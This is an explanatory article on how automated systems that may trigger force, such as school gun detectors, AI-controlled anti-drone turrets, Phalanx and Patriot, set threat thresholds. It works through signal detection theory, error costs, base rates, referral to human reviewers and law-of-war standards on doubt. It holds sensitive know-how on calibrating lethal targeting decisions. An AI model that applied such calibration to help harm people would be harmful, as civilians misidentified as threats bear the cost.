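# Setting threat-detection thresholds for autonomous systems that may use force

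## What a threat threshold is and which systems have one

A threat threshold is the amount of evidence an automated system requires before it treats a person or object as a threat and acts, whether by firing a machine gun or by sending a message that brings armed police to a school. A sensor gathers data, software reduces the data to a number, and the system acts if the number passes a preset value. Militaries use such systems against missiles, drones and sometimes people, and schools use them to watch for guns. The systems sometimes act against harmless people or objects and sometimes fail to act against dangerous ones, and the threshold largely sets the balance between these two errors. Signal detection theory, which is used to study that balance, began in the 1950s with engineers who wanted to measure how well an electronic receiver picked a radio signal out of noise.

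### One detection, from camera to dispatch

Omnilert, a security company in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from existing surveillance cameras for guns. In a presentation of its technology, Omnilert (2024) gave the timeline of one case. A person arrived at 5:05 p.m., the software flagged a weapon, and Omnilert verified the detection in 11 seconds. It verified a second group of detections in 9 seconds, and then an alert went to the customer's contact and first responders set out. The timeline ends at 5:13 p.m.

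Before software can flag an object in a camera frame, it has to find candidate objects among the pixels and score them. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes two common approaches. In one, a window of fixed size slides across the whole image while a model scores how closely each position matches the object. In the other, the software first proposes promising regions and examines only those. According to Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection Technology*, the company's software finds a human body, searches for a firearm close to it, and follows both through successive frames to judge whether the person is brandishing the gun.

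A threat score is the number a detector assigns to what its sensor picks up, with higher scores meaning a closer resemblance to a threat. The threshold is the score above which the system acts. Omnilert's system acts by sending an alert to the company's monitoring staff and then to school security, and school officials decide whether to involve the police (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

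So the people who review the images apply a second threshold, and the software's threshold can be well below theirs. In Baltimore County, Maryland, where the software searches images from about 9,500 school cameras, staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. Fewer than 1% warranted telling the police, The Banner reported, citing findings by the state's inspector general for education.

Omnilert's presentation advises against relying on the neural network's raw confidence levels. It recommends adding rules of thumb and a tracker, which checks that the software is evaluating the same object from frame to frame. The score compared with the threshold then depends on the network, the tracker and the rules, so a software update to any of them can change how readily the system acts, even if nobody changes the threshold.

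### Which systems have one

School gun detectors are the most widespread kind that can bring armed people to a civilian. Omnilert says it serves more than 600 schools. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reported that software of this kind had found six genuine guns in one school district, but elsewhere had raised an alarm over a bag of chips. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had agreed to help train a detector called Wi-AI but switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). These reports don't give an error rate, because nobody counted the guns the detectors missed or the harmless people they correctly ignored. The Maryland Center for School Safety (MCSS, 2025) is conducting a two-year study of how public middle and high schools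 can detect weapons and report them quickly to the police.

Armed sentries are spreading quickly because of the drone war in Ukraine. *Sky Sentinel* (Serowik, 2026), a US Army paper, examines a Ukrainian turret that combines a heavy machine gun with commercial sensors to detect, track and engage drones such as the Shahed-136 autonomously. Each turret costs $150,000, and short range and bad weather limit its use. By October 2026 Ukraine had installed 12 automated turrets with cameras and AI-controlled machine guns, according to CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (2026). The US Marine Corps has chosen a comparable weapon, the Bullfrog from Allen Control Systems, for its mobile air defence vehicles. The company markets it for use against drones, but it can also track and target people, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target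 people* (2026).

Larger air defences have had automatic modes for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles, can search, track and fire without a new command for each target, and Patriot missile batteries have an automatic mode that operators supervise. These systems often identify threats using limits on speed, heading and altitude, plus the reply to an electronic identification query, without needing a single learned score. The limits work as a threshold because loosening them makes the system act on more of what it tracks. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike, work the same way. Israel's Harpy, for example, homes in on radar transmitters and identifies targets by matching the signals it receives to the kinds of radar it is built to attack.

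These systems differ in what happens after a score crosses the threshold. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of operation. In semi-autonomous operation the machine stops and waits for approval, in supervised operation it continues unless a person intervenes, and in full autonomy nobody can intervene in time. A school gun detector is semi-autonomous, Phalanx is supervised, and a Harpy after launch is close to fully autonomous. Scharre argues that the damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how much time passes before a person can correct it. A badly set threshold is one such failure, and a turret can repeat the error until it runs out of ammunition.

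### Two distributions, four outcomes

When a camera films the same pistol many times, the score varies with the light, the distance, the angle and the hand around the grip, so the pistol produces a spread of scores. Harmless objects produce a spread too. Most phones score low, but a dark phone held at arm's length may score higher than a pistol half hidden by a coat. Signal detection theory represents the two spreads as bell curves (normal distributions) along the same axis, with the threats' curve further to the right. Where the curves overlap, the score alone cannot show whether an object is a threat.

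A threshold divides each curve into cases where the system acts and cases where it does not. Acting on a real threat is a hit, and failing to act on one is a miss. Acting when there is no threat is a false alarm, and not acting in that case is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the system acts on, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-threats that it acts on. Subtracting these from 100% gives the miss rate and the correct-rejection rate, so the first two rates are enough to describe the system's performance at that threshold.

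From them one can recover two quantities that matter separately. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative c means the system is readier to act. The formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

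where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* works through a case with 60 signals, of which the observer catches 47, and 60 non-signals, of which 21 set off a false alarm. These figures could describe a test of a gun detector. The hit rate is 0.783 and the false-alarm rate 0.35, with z-values of 0.784 and −0.385. So d′ is 1.17 and c is −0.20, which puts the threshold slightly below the midpoint between the two curves and makes the detector lean toward reporting a threat. (Landy measures the criterion from the centre of the non-signal curve, and so reports 0.385 for the same threshold.) The threshold can also be expressed as the likelihood ratio β, which is the likelihood of a score exactly at the threshold when there is a threat, divided by its likelihood when there is none.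 With bell curves of equal width, β equals e raised to the power c × d′, here about 0.79. This detector therefore acts on some evidence that slightly favours "no threat". Whether that is reckless depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how rare threats are.

Now leave the detector alone and move only its threshold. The table also shows a better detector for comparison.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Hit rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
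|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | −0.20 | 78% | 22% | 35% |
| 1.17 | 0.50 | 53% | 47% | 14% |
| 1.17 | 1.00 | 34% | 66% | 6% |
| 3.00 | 0.00 | 93% | 7% | 7% |

Raising the threshold cuts false alarms from 35% to 6%, but the detector then misses two in three threats. No threshold gives the first detector error rates close to those in the last row. Only better sensitivity lowers both errors at once, so a vendor's claim to have "cut false alarms" means little without the change in the miss rate.

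The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold setting. A detector that guesses gives a diagonal line, and as d′ grows, the curve bends toward the corner where hits are 100% and false alarms are zero. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, while improving the detector moves it to a different curve. Landy proves that the area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen signal scores higher than a randomly chosen non-signal. For d′ = 1.17, that chance is about 80%. The area is useful for machines because, unlike d′, it doesn't require the scores to form two bell curves of equal width, which a neural network's scores seldom do.

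Omnilert's tracker is meant to reach a better curve by gathering evidence over several frames. Averaging four frames would double d′, and averaging nine would triple it, if the errors were independent from frame to frame. They aren't, because the same hand in the same bad light gets nearly the same wrong score thirty times a second, so the gain is smaller and may be slight.

If a detector produces no false alarms in a test, d′ has no finite value, because z of zero is minus infinity. Landy gives a usual correction, which adds half a trial to each column of the affected row, so that no false alarms in 20 harmless cases count as half a false alarm in 21, or 2.4%. The correction is sensible, and it also shows that 20 harmless cases without a false alarm are only weak evidence of a very low false-alarm rate.

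### What the signal is supposed to be

The formulas leave the definition of a threat to whoever builds the test, who sets it by labelling the cases. For a gun detector the label is usually "gun" or "no gun", so the resulting d′ measures how well the software tells armed people from unarmed ones. Whether someone is armed is a physical fact at a given moment, whether they are dangerous is a prediction about what they will do, and whether they are a lawful target is a legal question. In war, the law generally permits attacks on enemy fighters, armed or not, and forbids attacks on those who have surrendered. A police officer's right to shoot usually depends on an imminent danger to life.

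People are often armed, dangerous or lawful targets without being all three. A plain-clothes officer in a school is armed but not dangerous to the pupils. A man who drives a car at a crowd is dangerous but has no weapon that a gun detector could find. In war, a soldier asleep in a barracks is a lawful target even though he is holding no weapon, while a soldier who is surrendering is not a lawful target, even if he still has a rifle on his back.

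A gun detector that never misses a gun or raises a false alarm will still make errors if it is used to identify dangerous people. In a town where 2% of harmless people visibly carry guns, it will wrongly flag 2% of harmless people as dangerous. No threshold can lower that rate without also missing attackers with guns, because they get the same scores as harmless carriers. The detector will also miss an attacker with a knife. Testing how well it detects guns reveals neither error.

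Developers recognize part of this problem. Omnilert justifies human verification by saying that "not every weapon represents the same threat", and its software looks for brandishing as well as for a gun. Posture does carry information about danger, but it is also a noisy proxy. In the October 2025 alarm over the bag of chips at Kenwood High School in Maryland, the inspector general found that the position and angle of a student's hand, not the bag, had triggered the software.

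The gap between recognising a target and judging whether it is dangerous and lawful to shoot is much narrower for some targets than for others. Recognising a Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone, over a Ukrainian city comes close to settling both questions, so a d′ measured on "Shahed or not" is nearly the number a commander needs. When a turret of the same general design tracks a person, recognising the target settles very little, and a good score against drones is no evidence that the system can judge whether that person is dangerous or may lawfully be shot.

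### When threat is a matter of degree

Ordinary signal detection theory also assumes that every case is either a signal or not. A holstered pistol, or a hunter with a rifle under one arm near a school, fits neither label well. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) drops this assumption and gives each case a degree of signal, s, and each response a degree, r, both between 0 and 1.

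Their own example comes from air traffic control, where US rules define a conflict as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. On a strict reading a separation of 6 miles is as much a non-event as one of 60, though controllers do not treat it so. Parasuraman and colleagues instead give a collision the value 1, a separation of 5 miles 0.9, one of 10 miles 0.5, and one of about 20 miles zero. Each event then belongs partly to several outcomes:

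- hit = min(s, r)
- miss = max(s − r, 0)
- false alarm = max(r − s, 0)
- correct rejection = min(1 − s, 1 − r)

With s = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the event is 0.8 hit, 0.1 false alarm and 0.1 correct rejection. The false alarm is there because the response was slightly stronger than the situation called for. If the holstered pistol rates s = 0.3 and a carload of officers responds with guns drawn (r = 0.9), the event is 0.3 hit and 0.6 false alarm. If the officers fire, r is 1, because a gunshot has no degrees, and the false-alarm share rises to 0.7. Ordinary scoring would record the pistol as "gun" and count each of these responses as a full hit.

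The hit rate is the sum of the hit values over all cases divided by the sum of s, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of the false-alarm values divided by the sum of 1 − s. In *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis* (2013), Szalma and Hancock do this for five trials and get a hit rate of 0.65 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15, which give a d′ of about 1.4 under the usual formula. Fuzzy rates come from sums of partial memberships and may not behave like ordinary ones, so they also checked whether that formula applies. The ROC curves in their experiments met the assumptions of the standard theory, which supports using it. The fuzzy method also gave higher sensitivity scores than the ordinary method when the cases were ambiguous. Because a higher d′ can come from the scoring method, buyers should not compare a fuzzy d′ with an ordinary one.

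The degree s measures the extent to which something is a threat, not the probability that it is one. A value of 0.5 means that everyone can see what is there and it is a halfway case, not that there is an even chance a gun is present. Szalma and Hancock illustrate this with roadside bombs. Insurgents hide explosives in small piles of trash, so a new pile is a threat to some degree even when it conceals nothing. Degrees suit "dangerous" fairly well but suit "lawful target" badly, because a person's legal status may be in doubt but is not a matter of degree.

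The method most needs a defensible way to assign s. Parasuraman and colleagues concede that such assignments are partly subjective, though not arbitrary. In air traffic control, they can at least start from a distance in miles, but there is no comparable measurement for a holstered pistol. Someone has to choose the value of 0.3, and if they chose 0.8 instead, the same shot would count mostly as a hit.

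## How the best threshold follows from error costs and the rarity of threats

Once every case has been labelled as a threat or a non-threat, signal detection theory gives a formula for where to set the threshold on the score axis. The formula depends on how common threats are and how much worse one kind of error is than the other. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) traces it to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. David Green and John Swets's 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, then made it standard in psychology.

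### Deriving the rule

Consider a turret that has just given an object the score x. It can fire or hold fire. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is than a correct rejection. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is than a hit. Firing then has an expected cost of F × P(no threat | x), where P(no threat | x) is the probability that an object with this score is harmless. Holding fire has an expected cost of M × P(threat | x). Firing is the cheaper choice when

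M × P(threat | x) > F × P(no threat | x)

or, after rearranging,

P(threat | x) / P(no threat | x) > F / M

On the left are the odds of a threat given the score, and on the right is the cost ratio.

Tests don't measure those odds directly, but they do give the likelihood ratio of a score. Bayes' rule supplies the missing step: the odds after seeing the score equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before seeing it, which are P(threat) / P(no threat). Putting that into the inequality gives the rule:

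act when p(x | threat) / p(x | no threat) > β, where β = [P(no threat) / P(threat)] × (F / M)

Because the rule picks the action with the lower expected cost at every score, no other way of using the score has a lower average cost. Landy derives the same rule with payoffs in place of costs. If the scores for threats and non-threats form bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so the rule becomes a single cut-off at the criterion c = ln β / d′.

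F and M are easy to get wrong because each is the difference in payoff between an error and the right decision. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) describes a simulation in which a false alarm loses 15 points, a miss loses 1, and a correct answer of either kind earns 10. A false alarm is therefore 25 points worse than the right decision and a miss is 11 points worse, so the cost ratio is 25/11, or about 2.3. Comparing only the points lost would give a ratio of 15.

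### A minimum probability of threat

Many people will find the rule easier to judge in its second form, which is to act when the probability of a threat exceeds F / (F + M). This minimum probability is 50% if both errors are equally bad, 91% (10/11) if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, and 9% (1/11) if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

Choosing a minimum probability therefore means choosing a cost ratio, even if unintentionally. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with mammograms. Ordering further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the minimum to 2% might catch 95 and alarm 50. By the formula, 5% is the best minimum if missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as alarming a healthy woman, and 2% is the best if it is 49 times as bad.

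The number also has to be a true probability where the system operates, and a detector's confidence percentage usually isn't one. Suppose a developer trains a network on equal numbers of pictures with and without guns, and it gives a frame a confidence of 99%. Even if that figure is right for the training mix, the odds of 99 to 1 apply only where half the frames contain a gun. Where one frame in 10,000 contains a gun, the odds are 9,999 times lower, and the probability is about 1%.

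### One threat in 10,000 encounters

Suppose a detector has d′ = 3 and one encounter in 10,000 involves a real threat. This detector is good by the standards of most diagnostic tests. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns list published d′ values of 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts and 2.0 for a blood test for prostate cancer, and note that researchers rarely report a d′ of 3 or more.

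At a neutral threshold (c = 0), the hit rate is 93% and the false-alarm rate is 6.7%. In 10,000 encounters, the system will probably catch the one threat, but it will also raise about 668 false alarms in the 9,999 harmless cases. Only about one alarm in 717 is real, which is a positive predictive value of 0.14%.

If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, then β = 9,999 × 10 = 99,990, its natural logarithm is 11.51, and the best criterion is 11.51 / 3 = 3.84. The threshold is now 2.34 standard deviations above the average threat, so the hit rate falls to about 1%. It is 5.34 standard deviations above the average harmless case, so there are about 5 false alarms per 100 million harmless cases.

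Suppose a system has 100 million encounters, of which 10,000 are threats, and each miss has a cost of 1 and each false alarm a cost of 10. A system that never acts has a total cost of 10,000. With the neutral threshold, the total is about 67 million, nearly all from false alarms. With the best threshold, the system stops 97 threats and acts against 5 harmless people, for a total of about 9,950. Tuning the threshold therefore avoids the neutral threshold's very large cost, but the result is only half a percent better than never acting, so no threshold makes this detector useful here.

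The same calculation for better detectors gives the following.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Best criterion (c) | Hit rate | False alarms per 100 million non-threats | Cut in total cost, compared with never acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.84 | 1% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2.88 | 19% | 54 | 14% |
| 5 | 2.30 | 58% | 78 | 50% |
| 6 | 1.92 | 86% | 44 | 82% |

At d′ = 6, the same rule catches about 86% of threats. β is the same in every row, so the whole improvement comes from the better detector.

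The rarity of threats affects β more than the error costs do, because it multiplies β by about 10,000 and the cost ratio multiplies it by only 10. Even if people judged the two errors equally bad, a detector with d′ = 3 would catch only 6% of threats at the best threshold. The neutral threshold would be best only if a miss were about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If threats made up half of all encounters and the cost ratio were still ten, the same detector would catch 77% of them at its best threshold. Swets and colleagues put the thresholds that people use in practice at β values between about 1/5 and 5, so 99,990 is far outside that range.

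The rarity of threats and the costs of errors often favor different thresholds. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener. Missing a bomb is terrible and searching one more suitcase is a nuisance, which argues for a low threshold, but bombs are rare, which argues for a high one. Intuitively, people tend to consider only the costs. When technicians inspect aircraft wings for cracks, a miss can endanger lives while a false alarm costs money, but Swets and colleagues point out that cracks are so rare that even a moderately strict threshold produces too many false alarms to handle.

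### Thresholds that stay put while the base rate moves

Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, complained that many important fields had not grasped the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. One of his examples, which he and his colleagues later revisited, was the blood test for HIV. Manufacturers had chosen the thresholds when laboratories were screening donated blood, and nobody changed them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infections per 100,000 people ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If error costs were the same for every group, the best β would fall from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors. Among company employees, about 0.3% of whom were infected, a person who tested positive on both the screening and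 confirmatory tests had a 13% chance of being infected.

Patriot missile batteries had a similar problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles over 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or about 4,600 sorties for every missile. With 60 firing units operating, there were millions of chances to mistake an aircraft for a missile. Patriot twice fired on coalition aircraft, and three crew members died. The board concluded that the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft. The system was set for a much higher base rate of threats than the operators met. The board also blamed the electronic friend-or-foe system and weak links between batteries.

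### Why overall accuracy is a poor standard

Overall accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. If each friendly sortie over Iraq counts as one decision, Patriot got about two wrong in 41,000, so it was more than 99.99% accurate. In the example with one threat in 10,000, a system that never acts is 99.99% accurate, and so is the d′ = 3 system with its best threshold.

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, a paper about weighting ethical considerations in simulated battles, describe an imaginary autonomous weapon in a scene with a column of armoured vehicles and no known civilians nearby. They set a minimum accuracy of 88% for the weapon, for illustration. They also assume that it detects 75% of targets and correctly recognises 92% of non-targets.

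If one classifier has both rates, its accuracy is an average of 75% and 92%, weighted by the shares of targets and non-targets among the objects it classifies. It meets the 88% standard only when fewer than about 24% of the objects are targets. The standard therefore gets easier to meet as targets get rarer, even though a larger share of the weapon's alarms are then false. With one target in 10,000 objects, accuracy is about 92%, but only about one alarm in 1,070 is real. The paper's other main figure, that 85% of the objects classed as targets really are targets, would require about 38% of the objects to be targets.

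Maximising accuracy also treats both errors as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that it is equivalent to minimising expected cost when both errors have equal costs. In the paper's example of criminal sentencing, this would make wrongful imprisonment exactly as bad as wrongful release. In Lynn and Barrett's simulation with the 2.3 cost ratio, the most accurate criterion (c = 0) is right 84% of the time and earns 7.1 points per decision, while the criterion that earns the most points (c = 0.4) is right 82% of the time and earns 7.5.

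The same conflict between accuracy and score appeared in an experiment with people. The 67 participants judged whether faces were angry, and they lost more points for missing an angry face than for a false alarm. Those who were readier to answer "angry" were less accurate but earned more points.

A requirement avoids these problems if it specifies the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately and also gives the base rate the buyer expects.

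### Capping the false-alarm rate

Many people would rather not put a number on the harm of shooting an innocent person. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson offered a method that avoids this by fixing the highest tolerable false-alarm rate and then getting as many hits as possible within that limit. They proved that the best rule is again to act when the likelihood ratio passes some value. The limit determines that value, so nobody has to state a cost ratio or a base rate. Scurich and colleagues recommend fixing one error rate for airport screening for that reason. Swets and colleagues accept the approach when a planner can say that one rate is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable.

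This approach is attractive for weapons because a limit is easy to write into a contract and protects harmless people to the same degree however common attackers are. With a weak detector, though, limiting one error rate can leave the other high. At d′ = 2, holding one error rate to 10% leaves the other at about 23%, and holding it to 1% leaves the other at about 62%, by Scurich and colleagues' figures.

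The cap still implies a judgement about costs. If the base rate is known, the cap can be used to calculate the cost ratio that would produce the same threshold. For d′ = 3 and one threat in 10,000, a cap of one false alarm per 1,000 non-threats gives a hit rate of 46%, and about 4% of the alarms are real. That threshold is best only if missing a threat is about 85 times as bad as a false alarm. A cap of one in a million gives a hit rate of 4% and is best if a false alarm is 1.7 times as bad as a miss. If a false alarm were ten times as bad as a miss, the cap would have to be about one in 20 million.

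Kaivanto and Steel (2019) reach the same conclusion about the thresholds scientists use for accepting hypotheses, arguing that nobody can weigh the consequences of error properly without knowing base rates. A cap on the false-alarm rate sensibly limits the risk to each harmless person the system sees, but the number of harmless people it acts against also depends on how many it sees. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, a battery that makes ten million observations of friendly aircraft would produce ten false alarms on average.

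### A third option

So far we have assumed that the system must either act or do nothing. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, showed in 1957 and 1970 how to choose when a system can also decline to decide. A system that may use force could decline by waiting for another look, shouting a warning or asking a person.

Suppose a miss still costs 1 and a false alarm 10, and asking costs E whether or not the object is a threat. If P is the probability of a threat, the expected cost is P for doing nothing, 10 × (1 − P) for acting and E for asking. Asking therefore has the lowest expected cost when P is between E and 1 − E/10, so these two values replace the single threshold.

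If interrupting a reviewer costs a thousandth as much as a miss, a system using the earlier detector with d′ = 3 should ask the reviewer whenever the probability of a threat is between 0.1% and 99.99%. It then refers 77% of threats and 1.2% of harmless cases, and acts without asking on about two threats in a million. If the reviewer always judges correctly, total cost is 65% lower than if the system never acted. The best single threshold lowered it by only 0.5% with the same detector, so adding the option to ask reduces cost more in this example than raising d′ from 3 to 5.

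Only about one referral in 150 would be a real threat. That rate would be intolerable if each referral brought armed police, but it is reasonable if each takes a few seconds of someone's attention. Fewer than 1% of alerts from the school detectors in Baltimore County warranted telling the police, but by this standard the detectors don't look badly set, as long as reviewers stop the other alerts from reaching the police.

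The benefit shrinks as the cost of asking rises. Against an incoming missile, waiting may be almost as bad as missing, and once E reaches 10/11 the band closes and only the single threshold is left. The 65% figure also leaves out human reviewers' mistakes, and even a perfect reviewer gains little from looking at the same bad picture. *Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) proves a version of this for systems that refer their hardest cases elsewhere. If a safe case and a fatal one look identical to the part of the system that decides when to refer, it will let both through at the same rate. Checking with a second camera or a radio query is therefore worth more than looking at the same frame again.

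Under Chow's rule, the threshold for referring a case depends on relative costs, so Qian also concludes that the people responsible must be able to change it when the stakes change.

### What the rule assumes

Nobody knows the cost ratio precisely, and who may set it is a legal and moral question. The uncertainty matters less when the detector is more sensitive. At d′ = 3, the best threshold catches 6% of threats if the ratio is 1 and 0.1% if it is 100. At d′ = 6, it catches 93% and 76%. People who disagree about costs by a factor of a hundred would still choose broadly similar thresholds for the better detector, which is another reason to spend money on sensitivity before arguing about thresholds.

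Base rates are no easier to find. Attacks are rare and unevenly spread, so a figure from last year or from another town may be wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose planners set the d′ = 3 detector for one threat in 10,000 encounters, but the actual rate is one in 100,000. In 100 million encounters, the system stops about 10 threats and acts against 5 harmless people. Since a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss in this example, the system does more harm than good. With the same mistake, the d′ = 6 detector would still cut the total cost of errors by 43%, compared with 70% at the correct setting.

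Sensitivity changes too. Lynn and Barrett stress that the best criterion moves further from the midpoint as d′ falls, as c = ln β / d′ implies, so a threshold that is right in clear weather is wrong in fog. If the d′ = 6 system is at its best setting and fog lowers the threats' scores until d′ is 3, its hit rate drops from 86% to under 3%. The harmless scores and the threshold have not changed, so false alarms continue at the same rate. Over 100 million encounters the system stops about 275 threats, but its 44 false alarms count as much as 435 missed threats, so it would be better to switch it off until the fog lifts.

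Attackers may also respond to the threshold. The US Transportation Security Administration picks passengers for quick screening partly at random, so that no attacker can rely on a favourable risk score. Scurich and colleagues calculated how this randomness affects errors, assuming that both kinds count equally and half the passengers are low-risk. At d′ = 3, a moderate amount of randomness nearly doubled the expected cost, from 0.07 to 0.13 per passenger. A designer of an armed system would face the same choice between a predictable threshold and extra errors, and random errors are harder to defend when they cause the system to fire.

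I would trust the assumed shape of the curves least. The figure of five false alarms per 100 million comes from a point 5.34 standard deviations out on an idealised bell curve, and real scores seldom follow the curve that far. A few harmless objects closely resemble threats. Suppose that one harmless encounter in 100,000 involves a replica pistol that gets the same scores as a real one. Then 100 million encounters include 10,000 threats and about 1,000 replicas. Since each false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss, the harm from acting on the replicas cancels the benefit of acting on the threats. The d′ = 6 detector, which had cut the total cost by 82%, is now slightly worse than no detector at its old threshold, and no other threshold gives more than a very small benefit. A test with 10,000 harmless objects would probably not include a replica unless the testers added one deliberately.

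If the threats' scores are more spread out than the harmless ones, the likelihood ratio can rise again at the very bottom of the scale, so a single cut-off is no longer the best rule. In principle, the remedy is to estimate the likelihood ratio from data and apply β to that instead of to the raw score. The estimate has to be accurate near the threshold, but when β is near 100,000, almost no test data fall there. Qian similarly argues that past records are least reliable about how often extreme events occur, and that a well-run system stops producing the labelled disasters from which a detector could learn. Developers then have to use simulations, old incidents or other people's failures. Confirming a rate of 5 in 100 million by direct trial would take many millions of harmless cases.

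## What law and ethics say about the cost of each error

The calculations above assumed a cost ratio of ten. People setting real thresholds have less freedom, because the law of war and the law on police use of force both limit how readily anyone may shoot when unsure. Legal standards use words like "doubt", "reasonable" and "imminent" rather than ratios, so somebody has to turn those words into a number before software can apply them.

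### How much doubt the law of war allows

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds 174 states, though not the United States. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) creates a presumption of civilian use for objects such as houses, schools and places of worship. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military before they attack it.

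The treaty doesn't define how much doubt counts. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, compares how states interpret it in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*. The Netherlands gives a person the benefit of any uncertainty until there is proof to the contrary, and Spain has a similar rule. France and the United Kingdom apply the rule only when doubt is substantial, and they don't let it override a commander's duty to protect troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, says the acceptable level of doubt depends on what is at stake. Many military lawyers ask whether a reasonable attacker would have held fire in the same circumstances.

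A turret would behave very differently under each of these readings. A detector is rarely certain when its scores for threats and non-threats overlap, so a turret following a literal "any doubt" rule would almost never fire at a person. Under the French and British reading, it would need one threshold for ordinary conditions and a lower one when troops are in danger. The ICRC's reading is closest to the cost formula, because the probability it requires rises with the harm a mistake would do and falls as the target's military value grows.

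For years, the United States rejected a legal presumption that people and objects are protected from attack. Its 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law, which binds all states, contained one. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised the manual to require commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates otherwise. They may still attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. The department stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

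Brian Cox objected in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* that lawyers would have to advise commanders to presume civilian status without being able to state how much certainty overcomes the presumption. His article appeared on Articles of War, a law blog based at West Point, the US Army's academy. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change could endanger civilians and warfighters alike. The problem Cox describes is harder to handle in a machine, because software needs a numerical threshold, while a commander can act on a feeling of being sure enough.

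Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, welcomed the revision in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023). But he thinks it is a mistake to look for a single level of certainty that every attack must reach, as he had already argued with a US Army lawyer in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019). In his view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. He adds that attackers should reduce that value to account for the chance that the attack fails or that success doesn't bring the hoped-for advantage.

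The discount can substantially raise the required probability. Suppose that killing an enemy commander has a value of 10 and killing a civilian by mistake does a harm of 5 on the same scale. By the formula, an attacker needs a 33% probability that the man in view is the commander. But if the strike has a 60% chance of killing him, and his death has a 50% chance of disrupting his unit, the expected value is only 3 and the required probability rises to 63%. A designer could follow Schmitt's view by giving each type of target its own threshold, but someone would have to update the values as the battle changed.

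### Looking again before firing

Article 57 may matter more to a designer than the rule on doubt, because it governs what an attacker does before deciding. Haque's example is the coalition airstrike that killed four members of the Razzo family in Mosul, Iraq, in September 2015. Drones had filmed the family's homes for 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, which the coalition took as evidence of "access control" at an Islamic State site. The coalition did not count the absence of weapons against that reading, since fighters at such sites often hide them.

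In signal detection terms, the likelihood ratio of this evidence was close to 1. Men open gates at family homes about as often as at headquarters, so the footage should hardly have changed anyone's estimate. Haque argues that verification requires evidence inconsistent with the target being civilian. He also found nothing in the coalition's report to suggest that more surveillance was impractical.

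For an automated weapon, a score above the threshold therefore isn't always enough to justify an attack. If the system has time for another look, or a person could check by radio, Article 57 requires the attacker to do so. The earlier calculation treated checking as an option to be weighed against its drawbacks, but the law requires it whenever it is feasible.

The law also takes into account what an attacker can know. Under the "Rendulic Rule", which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* applies this to autonomous weapons. An infantryman clearing a trench can see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, while a pilot often can't, so the law demands more of the infantryman. The article also argues that an anti-tank weapon is not unlawful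 just because it might mistake construction vehicles for tanks. Whether its use is lawful depends on where commanders send it, how many civilian vehicles they should expect there and what other weapons they have.

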